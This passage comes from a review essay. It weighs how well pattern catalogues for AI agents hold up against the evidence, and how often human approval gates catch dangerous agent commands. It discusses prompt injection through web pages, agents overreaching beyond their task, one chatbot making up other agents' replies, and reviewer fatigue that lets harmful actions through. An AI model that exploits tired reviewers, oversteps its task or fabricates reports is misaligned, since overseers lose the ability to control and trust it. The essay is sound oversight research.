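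The tests check that the required parts exist, carry the right labels and connect correctly. Using them therefore removed structural errors from programs that had already mostly behaved correctly. The experiment did not examine whether a sound structure makes later changes safer, though it may well do so. The tests also miss errors outside the structure, as Cunha and Pombo acknowledge, so a program could pass them all and still show a private record to a stranger.

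Researchers could separate these explanations by testing five groups of novices. Four groups would get the same security advice, but the catalogue would cover either one task or many, and either the novices or a specialist would choose the entries that apply. The fifth group would get no advice. Professional attackers would then try to break into the systems without knowing which group had built each one. If having a specialist choose the entries made systems harder to break into and narrowing the catalogue did not, publishing shorter catalogues would be a waste of effort.

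### Liking patterns and benefiting from them

The students in the banking experiment preferred having patterns, although the patterns made no detectable difference to their work. In the air traffic experiments, too, ratings of usefulness did not match results. Students rated the short catalogue as clearly more useful than the long one for finding threats (3.64 out of five against 3.07), but their results with it were not clearly better. Professionals with security knowledge did much better work with a catalogue, yet they rated the method slightly less useful than their colleagues without one did (3.64 against 3.77).

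Sometimes opinion and performance agree. In the template experiments, 80% of the 111 participants who received templates were favourable towards them, and as a group they did find more requirements. But the opinions alone would not have distinguished this case from the banking experiment. Perhaps novices like patterns because having somewhere to start is reassuring. The reassurance has some value, as confident people may be more willing to take on security work, but it becomes dangerous if they also stop asking specialists for help.

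Many catalogues have little except opinion to support them. For example, Maloku, Klymenko and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Starts with UI*, present eight patterns to help interface designers protect people's privacy. They prepared the catalogue carefully, reviewing 102 earlier works and interviewing 15 practitioners about the pressures they face. They validated it in two workshops and a follow-up survey with 11 people. They planned each workshop as 45 minutes of introduction and 45 of discussion, mainly to collect feedback on the catalogue's structure and content.

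Maloku and colleagues call the result "expert-validated", which overstates the participants' expertise. Five of the 11 participants had only limited design experience, which the researchers define as entry-level work or a hobby. Two were students and one was a marketing manager. Their comments may have made the catalogue clearer but, like comments in a writers' workshop, can't show that it works. They also can't show that designers will use it when privacy isn't part of the assignment, and Chung's designers mostly didn't in that situation.

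In a better trial, working designers would all design something ordinary, such as a food delivery app, from a brief that does not mention privacy. Half of them would be given the catalogue. Judges who did not know which designers had it would then measure how much unnecessary personal data each app collects.

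## What pattern catalogues exist for AI agents and human-AI teams?

The advice in AI pattern catalogues ranges from letting a user retrieve an email from the spam folder to passing a law. The patterns come from research papers, existing products and the authors' own experience. Most catalogues include a demonstration of the patterns on an example system, but no measurement of whether the system became safer.

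### The main catalogues

The broadest catalogue comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) complain that ethical AI principles leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms", and that technical work concentrates on the few principles that suit mathematical treatment, such as privacy and fairness. They searched academic databases and Google for practical solutions published up to July 2022, and kept 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other organisations. An item had to present a solution or a tool, but the listed criteria did not include evidence that it worked.

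By 2023 the catalogue had 63 patterns, according to *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). The 24 governance patterns are for regulators, managers and development teams, and range from regulation to staff training. The 17 process patterns cover stages of development such as testing, and the 22 product patterns describe parts of the AI system. The online version, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, also maps the patterns to the EU's AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The online version's licence forbids publishing altered versions, which could discourage revision as copyright did with Alexander's book.

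*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a second CSIRO catalogue, describes 18 patterns for software architects and developers who build agents. Most concern how an agent plans, uses tools or works with other agents. Three relate closely to oversight. In Human Reflection, a person comments on the agent's plan until satisfied with it. Multimodal Guardrails filter the AI model's inputs and outputs, and an Agent Evaluator tests the agent before and after release. Liu and colleagues started from a review of 57 studies, then searched more widely for systems that already used each solution. Their chart shows which patterns are alternatives and which work together, with the strengths and drawbacks of each.

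Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, list 46 patterns for organisations in which many agents and people work together. They drew on recent AI research, industry practice and their experience with standards for large computer systems. Thirteen patterns coordinate several participants, 22 are for single agents that pursue goals, and 11 are for simpler components that carry out one task, such as extracting data from a document.

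Microsoft's HAX (human-AI experience) patterns are for product teams, including designers, engineers and managers. They cover eight of Microsoft's 18 guidelines on human-AI interaction. Microsoft derived the patterns from research and hundreds of examples in everyday AI products, after teams had struggled to choose between different ways of following the guidelines. *Pattern 9A* has a clear condition for use: the system sorts items into two classes, such as spam and not spam. It recommends letting the user move an item from one class to the other, but this only helps with mistakes that the user notices, and people rarely look through their spam.

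Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues write team design patterns, which divide work and moral decisions between people and machines. In a rescue team, for instance, one arrangement might let a drone search on its own while a person decides whom to help first. Another might let the drone make routine choices and pass the morally difficult ones to the person. The second arrangement saves the person's time, but it fails if the drone doesn't recognise that a choice is difficult. Community efforts include a set of 45 delegation patterns and a collection called *AI Oversight Patterns*.

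The table compares the four catalogues from CSIRO, Microsoft, and Milosevic and Rabhi.

| Catalogue | Source of the patterns | Main parts of an entry | Links between patterns | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRO, responsible AI | Review of 274 academic and other items | Context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, known uses | Related patterns, stages of development | Walk-through of a chatbot project |
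| Liu and colleagues, agents | Review of 57 studies and a wider search | The same, plus forces | Related patterns, selection chart | Use in their own research projects |
| Milosevic and Rabhi | AI research, industry practice, experience | What, why, mechanisms, type of agent, references | Patterns that build on, complement or replace each other | Design for matching patients to clinical trials |
| Microsoft, HAX | Product examples and research | Problem, solution, when to use, how to use, benefits, pitfalls | Numbering by guideline | Examples from products |

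Microsoft's format is the only one of the four with a separate field for common pitfalls. Microsoft also asks authors to state when to use a pattern, which can help a designer choose between similar entries. For example, *Pattern 11C* explains a result by showing the user the properties of the system's outputs, while 11B is for cases where the user needs to understand how the system works in general. However, the HAX patterns mostly concern a person looking at a system's output, and an agent may take hundreds of actions while nobody is looking.

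### An entry on switching off the AI

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a product pattern in the responsible AI catalogue, is the closest thing there to an emergency stop. It recommends a control that lets users turn the AI component on or off while the system is running, so that they make this choice instead of the designer.

The entry's solution includes more than a switch. In critical situations, a human expert can approve or override the AI's decisions before the system carries them out. A fallback can return the system to its earlier state after a bad decision, and a guard can restrict the AI to conditions it was built for. Users also get a way to report failures and near misses. These suggestions are sensible, but each is a separate design problem. For example, the fallback can't recall a payment that has already reached a thief, and the guard has to detect that conditions have changed.

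Under drawbacks, CSIRO warns that performance will depend heavily on the parts of the system that don't use AI. This is useful because a switch only makes a system safer if something competent takes over. CSIRO also warns that the pattern may cause problems in systems that have to respond almost instantly, especially if the user keeps switching the AI on and off. Yet all three known uses are vehicles: Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's self-driving cars with human safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus that a member of staff can switch to manual control by braking.

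The context section is a single sentence saying that AI systems "should" support human autonomy. That applies to every AI system, so it can't help a designer decide whether a particular system needs the pattern. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* has guidelines on the same idea, "Support efficient invocation" and "Support efficient dismissal", with examples from PowerPoint and Microsoft Forms. A PowerPoint user can take as long as they like to dismiss an unwanted suggestion, but a driver may have a second or two to notice the danger and take control.

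A designer would therefore need to know how quickly the person must react, what they need to see, and how to keep them alert when the AI rarely fails. The entry covers none of this. Its known uses show that manufacturers install such controls, but include no figures on how often people use them in time. The entry also has no field for known failures, such as the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away from the road.

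The first benefit CSIRO lists is increased trust. Elsewhere, it distinguishes trust, which is what people believe about a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that trust. An off switch that nobody could reach in time might still increase trust, which would make people less safe.

The name AI Mode Switcher is also ambiguous. When Lu and colleagues apply the pattern to a chatbot project, they use the name for an approval gate, where developers must review and approve the settings suggested by machine learning before release. One team could build an emergency stop and another could set up a review meeting, and both could report that they had adopted the pattern, so the name would be a poor basis for a shared vocabulary.

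### An entry on how an agent works

ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is the first pattern in Milosevic and Rabhi's catalogue. An agent writes out its reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and reasons again. An agent investigating a failed payment might suspect an expired card, look up the card, find that it is valid, and decide to check the bank's error messages instead.

The entry explains this loop clearly and gives two benefits, that the agent can adapt when something unexpected happens and that people can read its reasoning when they look for faults. It also lists six related patterns, such as Tool-Using Agent, which ReAct needs to take actions, and cites the 2022 paper that introduced ReAct.

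The entry lists no drawbacks. Milosevic and Rabhi define a pattern as including the consequences of applying it, but their template has no field for consequences. A designer could learn from the entry that written reasoning is "essential for debugging and trust", but not that a model's written reasoning can differ from whatever produced the action. The entry also omits the well-known weakness that instructions hidden in a web page can mislead an agent that decides its next step from what it has just read.

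The ReAct entry also doesn't explain when to use a different pattern. An obvious alternative in the same catalogue is Plan-then-Execute, in which the agent completes its plan before acting. The choice matters a lot for oversight because a reviewer can read a complete plan and approve it once. With ReAct, the later steps don't exist until the agent has taken the earlier ones, so the reviewer must either approve each step or let the agent run.

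The catalogue also includes Human-in-the-Loop, the pattern that would bring in this reviewer. Milosevic and Rabhi recommend it for decisions that affect patient safety, money or legal rights. But they group it with patterns for adaptation and learning rather than governance, and they leave to future work any advice on when an agent should defer to human judgement. Most organisations would need that advice from a catalogue, because adding a person to a diagram is easy.

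### Which patterns come from practice?

A catalogue may use the same format for well-tried methods and for ideas that nobody has built. CSIRO's governance patterns include fault tree analysis, which safety engineers have used for decades to work backwards from a possible accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The product patterns include Verifiable Ethical Credential, a cryptographic certificate that users could check to confirm that an AI system complies with ethical principles. According to Lu and colleagues, someone still needs to build the public infrastructure for issuing and checking such certificates. Their example, SecureKey, manages people's identities, so it shows that the cryptography works but not that anyone can certify an AI system's ethics.

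How the CSIRO team identified patterns helps to explain the mixture. For example, they created the pattern Federated Learner because a few papers used federated learning to protect privacy, since it trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. They then looked for known uses in the material they had collected and in a further search. Pattern authors traditionally start with several working systems and look for what they have in common. Starting with the solution instead makes it easier to accept a loosely related system as a known use.

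Some of the agent patterns have strong support from practice. For guardrails, Liu and colleagues cite products from Nvidia, Meta and the company Guardrails AI, and for evaluators they cite Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI institute. Human Reflection has three known uses, which would satisfy the rule of three, but all are research projects. In one, a robot uses human feedback to recognise objects. In another, people and an AI system argue about decisions they disagree on, and in the third, feedback improves recommendations. As the entry describes them, none of the three follows the pattern, in which a user or an expert revises an agent's plan until they approve it.

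The forces in this entry are weak as well. Liu and colleagues list two: agents should follow people's preferences, and people should be able to contest an agent's output. Both are reasons to involve a person, so they don't compete. The obvious opposing force, the reviewer's limited time and attention, is missing. The listed drawbacks include vague feedback and the overhead of repeated exchanges with the agent, but not the risk that a reviewer approves a bad plan.

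Another of Liu and colleagues' patterns, Voting-based Cooperation, has several agents vote on an answer, on the grounds that their combined decision will be more reliable than a single agent's. One known use they cite as support is an experiment in which AI models and people voted on 24 urban projects. The people's preferences varied, while the models tended to make the same choices. This finding belongs under drawbacks, because voting helps much less when the voters share the same errors.

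Milosevic and Rabhi describe their 46 patterns as "validated", but they write that agentic AI has so far used only simple design patterns, and name ReAct, Tool Use, Planning and Reflection. Many of the others, such as Caching, Access Control and Audit Trail, have a long record in ordinary software, but not necessarily with agents. For example, an audit trail that records every database query may be easy to check when a program makes the same ten queries each night, but nearly useless when an agent makes thousands of different ones. The pattern template asks for references, not known uses, so a reader can't easily tell which patterns have a record with agents.

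Microsoft's patterns are the most firmly based on existing products, though most examples in the HAX Design Library are Microsoft's own, with a few from companies such as Pinterest and Grammarly. Product examples show that a solution is feasible and that somebody chose it, but not that it helped.

Publishing proposed patterns is fine, and Chung's team made the status of theirs clear by calling them "pre-patterns". AI catalogues could also label each entry, perhaps as proposed, evaluated or validated, the grades that Riehle and colleagues recommend. Most of the oversight patterns described here would be graded as proposed.

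### Demonstrations

Lu and colleagues, who include people from the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian, demonstrate CSIRO's responsible AI catalogue on a chatbot for financial services. They go through six stages of development, from planning to monitoring, and recommend patterns for the risks at each stage. Some of the results are specific. At the planning stage, a pattern for collecting users' needs leads to a request from an Indigenous customer for answers in an Indigenous language as well as English. A second pattern turns this request into a requirement that the team can test.

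Lu and colleagues conclude that the case shows that the catalogue is useful. They found a relevant pattern for each risk they thought of, but they had helped to write the catalogue, so they knew where to look. They also did not compare their results with those of a team working without it. The exercise led them to add two patterns. One was K-fold cross-validation, a standard way of testing a model on different portions of the data, which any competent data scientist at a bank would already know.

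Milosevic and Rabhi demonstrate 15 of the 46 patterns in a system that matches patients with clinical trials, introducing five in each of three stages.

| Stage | Patterns added |
|---|---|
| First working version | ReAct, data extraction, data transformation, validation, memory |
| Use within one organisation | Access control, compliance, audit trail, Human-in-the-Loop, explanation |
| Use across many sites | Orchestration, communication between agents, negotiation, planning, translation between terminologies |

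The first version reads patient records and assesses who is eligible, but only the second adds access controls and gives a physician the final say. Milosevic and Rabhi call only the second version ready for production, so they are not proposing to enrol patients without a doctor. However, their description doesn't limit the first version to invented records, and a hurried team could easily load real ones. They also recommend adding governance patterns as the need emerges, which carries the same risk.

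They present the case as validation of their approach and specify some formal rules for the system, such as a ban on AI agents making the final enrolment decision. They do not report how many patients the system matched correctly or how often a physician caught a mistake. As evidence of practical benefits, they point to improvements in mining, oil and gas, and manufacturing, citing a web page by XMPRO, the company that sells the systems and has collaborated with Milosevic.

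Liu and colleagues used some of their patterns in their own research projects, including an assistant that helps people learn mobile apps. They acknowledge that most of the benefits and drawbacks in the catalogue still need to be quantified, which would help show whether the patterns are effective.

None of these three papers measures whether a catalogue led to safer systems. That would require comparing systems built with and without the catalogue, as Yskout's group did for security patterns in the banking experiment. The result of that experiment is a reason not to assume that these catalogues make systems safer.

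### Patterns that agents read and write

In *Patterns for a New Generation*, Corneli, Danoff and colleagues (2026) propose that AI agents should read, choose and write patterns themselves. They presented the idea at the 2025 PLoP conference, with a prototype that runs on top of the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Their motive is close to Alexander's. Code hides many decisions from people who can't program, and these people could question an agent's decisions more easily if it worked from patterns in plain language.

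In the prototype, an agent picks a pattern that suits the user's intention and records why. After using the pattern, it records what happened. Each pattern gives a context, a tension between two considerations, an action, a reason for the action and next steps for gathering evidence. It may also have a field for evidence.

The choice of pattern is partly random. Each candidate *i* gets a score *G*ᵢ, where lower is better, and the agent picks it with probability

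*p*ᵢ = exp(−*G*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−*G*ⱼ/τ).

The number τ controls how much the scores matter. If two patterns have scores 0.1 apart and τ is 0.2, the agent picks the better one about 62% of the time. If τ is 0.02, it does so about 99% of the time. Some randomness is useful for trying out new design ideas, and Corneli and colleagues want patterns to guide agents, not control them. But an agent that adopts an approval gate 62% of the time skips it the other 38%, so required safety measures would need a different mechanism.

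The agent also favours patterns with a higher confidence rating, which the software calculates from the pattern's text. A pattern with neither evidence nor next steps starts at 0.2, one with only next steps at 0.4, one with both at 0.8 and one with only evidence at 0.9. As described, the rating depends on whether these fields are present and not on how good the evidence is, whereas Alexander's stars recorded somebody's subjective judgement. An author could raise a pattern's rating from 0.2 to 0.9 by adding a poor piece of evidence, or from 0.8 to 0.9 by deleting the plan to gather more.

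The agent-written examples are fluent and plausible. Under one, an agent should declare, before any risky action, which parts of a system a failure could affect and how to undo the damage. The stated reason is that declared boundaries shorten diagnosis and reduce harm, but the example cites no evidence. Under another, an agent should package each action so that people can log, repeat or undo it. This is essentially the Gang of Four's Command pattern, and its next step is to record one concrete use. Corneli and colleagues define a pattern as something that has survived repeated use and review, with its failures recorded, so by their definition this example is only a candidate.

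A better example is a pattern that came from a real failure, though at only one small company. Danoff, who runs the company alone, gave five chatbots the roles of executives and copied messages between them. Google's Gemini kept making up the other chatbots' replies, so the group adopted a pattern that forbids any agent from speaking for another.

Corneli and colleagues warn that following the template doesn't make a pattern good. The warning applies beyond their prototype, because Milosevic and Rabhi acknowledge that they documented and organised their catalogue with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, though they credit the concepts and expertise to people. A complete, well-organised entry used to suggest that somebody had at least spent time on the problem, but a language model can now produce one in seconds.

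### When the reader is a coding agent

One of the main drawbacks of a catalogue is the time that people such as Wania's students have to spend reading it. A coding agent can search thousands of pages almost instantly, so a catalogue for agents could include long sections on exceptions and failures.

An experienced architect who reads the entry on AI Mode Switcher may know from other projects that people are slow to take over. An agent may have this information too, but not the fact that the night shift at a particular company has one supervisor for 40 machines. Unless someone writes such facts down, the agent has to guess whether the pattern suits the setting.

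Programmers already overuse the Singleton pattern, and AI may make overuse of patterns worse. Corneli and colleagues recommend telling a chatbot not to use patterns by default, because otherwise "it probably will use them everywhere". An agent can add a dozen approval gates to a program as easily as one, and people then have to answer all the requests.

Coding agents would make catalogues much easier to test. The banking experiment was too small to detect a moderate benefit reliably, but researchers could have an agent build the same system hundreds of times, giving it the catalogue for half of them, and then try to break into each one. The result would apply only to that model and that task, and researchers would have to repeat the test for each new model, but this would still cost far less than recruiting students.

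Oversight patterns have a further problem, because the agent that chooses a pattern may be the one it is meant to restrain. A coding agent that sets up approval for its own actions also decides which actions count as risky. Corneli's prototype can check the record of which patterns an agent used only against the log of the same session. Checking it against the finished code or its tests is future work, so for now a person has to look at the code to find out whether an approval gate exists.

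## Does human approval of an agent's actions catch mistakes?

An approval gate in the code still needs a person to answer its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 86% of reviewers approved a clearly dangerous command. Reviewers did better in other studies, but mostly where harmful requests were common. The gate can catch mistakes, but only under conditions that catalogue entries such as Human Reflection omit.

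### The approval gate as a pattern entry

*Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) shows how a programmer can add an approval gate with one line of code in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The programmer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the agent tries to use the tool, the run stops and returns the pending request with a saved copy of the agent's state. A person approves or rejects the request, and the agent resumes from the saved state. Holloran, a software developer, calls the pause the easy part and says the hard parts are choosing which actions to gate, deciding what the reviewer sees, and handling what happens between approval and action.

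In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed another 115. The entry below draws on their advice, Holloran's advice, and lecture slides from UT Austin. Its context is as brief as the one in CSIRO's entry on switching off the AI.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Approval gate |
| Context | An agent can take actions that are costly or hard to undo. |
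| Problem | The agent may misunderstand its task, go beyond it, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads. |
| Forces | Checking every action uses up the time the agent saves. Checking only a few may miss the harmful one. Each extra request leaves less attention for the others. |
| Solution | Therefore, sort actions by the damage a mistake would do. Let the agent take cheap, reversible actions, and log them. Before it moves money, deletes anything or sends data outside, make it stop and show a person the exact action and its effect. Run only the action that the person approved, and run it once. |
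| Benefits | A refusal stops the harm before it happens, and the log shows who decided. |
| Drawbacks | Work waits for the reviewer. Reviewers may stop reading, and the log looks the same whether they read or not. |
| Known uses | Claude Code, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Vercel's AI SDK |
| Related patterns | Plan-then-Execute, where a person can approve a whole plan; Audit Trail, for the actions that run without a gate |

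The solution is to show the reviewer the exact action, because the agent's own explanation is unreliable. The model that wrote the explanation also chose the action, so if an attacker has misled the model, its explanation will mislead the reviewer too. Holloran gives the example of a screen that reads "Refund $940.00 of $94.00". A reviewer can see that mistake in a second, but couldn't see it if the screen only said that the agent was processing the customer's refund.

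The action can also change after the reviewer approves it. The UT Austin slides therefore tie the approval to a digest, a short code computed from the prepared action, and have the program check that the action still matches the digest before running it. Holloran says reviewers should be able to approve only what they could do themselves. Otherwise a support worker who can't issue a $5,000 refund could get one issued by approving the agent's request.

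Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners weigh an action's scope and risk, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent, and where it is running. They recommend letting a reviewer say whether a refusal covers one action or the whole approach, since an agent that is refused one command for deleting a folder may try another. They also warn against turning repeated approvals into a standing permission, because the reviewer may just have been tired.

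### What reviewers catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, though some of that drop may have come from testers who clicked quickly and so got through more prompts.

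The testers had no files of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic was also announcing auto mode, which replaces the prompts with an AI classifier that blocks risky actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and human reviewers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so they would have added little to it.

Practitioner posts often repeat a more favourable figure, that people miss about a third of risky commands. It comes from scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which analyses more than 40,000 plays of a browser game. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and the game had told players to expect them. The game's author points out that threats are far rarer in daily work.

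The game is more useful for comparing kinds of command. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the disk, but 35% of those that went outside the task, such as reading the stored keys to a cloud account. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which 65% approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and the agent's history showed the script just above the prompt. Players also refused many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands.

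In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review finished work. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

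Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though repairing the code must account for some of the difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect came in the very next task, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

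In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who do not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of this overreach. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

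| Study | Reviewers | What they had to catch | How common it was | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A hidden defect in code | Two of six tasks | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | Actions beyond the task | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| scalex.dev | Players in 40,000 games | Risky commands | About a third of commands | 66% |

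These studies differ in many ways, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, in the three with better results, about a third or more of the items were bad, and people who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. A working agent may make one harmful request among hundreds of good ones, so ordinary use is probably closest to the first row.

### Approval fatigue in everyday use

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites it as a reason for replacing approval prompts and reports that users accept 93% of them. The later announcement gives 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.5%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, and that contrast is better evidence of fatigue,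 though they may reject a plan only because they want a different one.

Many users turn off approval prompts for some or all actions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

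Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections and to stop Claude when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who interrupts a slow agent is not necessarily watching for dangerous commands, many of which take effect in under a second.

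Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of agent action, from reading secret files to going online. 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were nearly as likely to do this as the rest (61% versus 67%), and the gap could easily be chance.

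Developers who knew about the risks did not review agents' actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. These findings are self-reported, though people seldom exaggerate this sort of failing.

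*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in code review among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes proposed by agents in public projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the trend held after controlling for the date and the size of the change. It was less successful at detecting low effort from the wording of comments, half of which were 11 words or shorter.

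Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the trend better than growing, well-founded trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But all four main agents received updates during the study, and better code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments. Without a measure of code quality, nobody can tell from these data whether the reviewers became careless or learned that the agents were reliable.

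### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Researchers had seen similar problems with older machines. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Automating the routine part of a job leaves a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. But supervisors get less practice at the job and lose track of what the machine is doing, so they are poorly prepared to take over.

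Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In the short term, a stream of approval requests wears down the reviewer's attention. Over time, people who delegate their work stop practising the skills they need to judge it, and beginners may never learn them. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that discourage people from looking further.

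The evidence for these claims is uneven.

| Claim | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls as requests pile up | Anthropic's test; code-review data with a rival explanation | Research on repeated warnings and alerts |
| People trust a reliable system too much | Confident misses in the programming experiment | Decades of research on automation bias |
| Supervisors lose their skills | Self-reports, but no measurements of skill over time | Bainbridge's argument; studies of deskilling and of writing with AI |
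| Careless approvals make agents harder to oversee | No direct evidence | Research on chatbots that flatter their users |

The claim about lost skills is the most important for organisations that plan to rely on human oversight for years, but its evidence comes mainly from older automation and other uses of AI. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, a task very different from checking an agent's commands. Dissanayake and colleagues studied people who use agents and found that frequent users were no worse at fixing hidden defects than people who seldom used them. That study had only 36 participants, so it is weak evidence against the claim.

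Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference is real but doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users, who approve less and interrupt more, may already be adapting.

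Their remedies include breaks, rotating reviewers, regular practice without AI, and choosing reviewers who gain nothing by approving. The most useful remedy is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic's vendor did. This count can be used to estimate the share of real mistakes the reviewer misses. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge staff.

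### What effective oversight requires

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a more general test for oversight, which is whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer has to understand enough to recognise when to intervene and have enough control to do it. Their framework came out of a 2025 computer science seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, and partly responds to laws that require human oversight.

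An approval gate lets a reviewer stop an action by refusing it, but doesn't ensure that the reviewer understands the action. That understanding depends on the reviewer's knowledge, the information on the screen and the time the employer allows. Gaube and colleagues argue that designers have to address these human, technical and organisational factors together, and by that standard the usual gate is incomplete.

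The framework distinguishes three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person overrides errors and leaves good work alone, ideally so that the person and the AI do better together than either would separately. An approval gate is meant for error detection. Players of the browser game who blocked everything detected every threat, but they failed at synergy because they also blocked the agent's good work.

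Gaube and colleagues also recommend several layers of oversight. In one example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a single patient, while a system designer watches for a decline in performance over many cases and a compliance officer can demand retraining. For an approval gate, the second layer would be someone who tracks what share of planted errors reviewers catch and changes the gate when that share falls. The framework consists of definitions and a template, so it can help people design these layers but is not evidence that they work.

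### Asking less often

The obvious answer to approval fatigue is to ask less often, as the entry's solution does. An invented example shows when this helps. An agent makes 200 requests a day, one of them harmful. A reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests when reading properly and 10% when clicking through. If the gate covers all 200 requests and the reviewer reads a quarter of them, the chance of catching the harmful one is

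0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

Now suppose a rule sends the reviewer only 20 requests a day, which include the harmful one 80% of the time, and the reviewer reads them all. The chance becomes

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Over 100 days, the full gate stops 30 harmful requests and the selective gate stops 72. Of the 28 that get past the selective gate, the reviewer misses eight and never sees the other 20. With the selective gate, the reviewer reads 20 requests a day instead of 50. A reviewer facing all 200 requests a day would have to read about 155 of them to match the selective gate.

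The selective gate does better only if its rule flags more than a third of the harmful requests, since 0.30 ÷ 0.9 is one third. With a weaker rule, the organisation would be safer asking about every request, even if the reviewer skips most of them. If reviewers at a full gate catch only 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, a rule that flags about 15% is enough.

This calculation assumes that a reviewer with a short queue will read all of it, but Yan's experiment gives a reason to doubt this. One group of 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Their rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked about every action.

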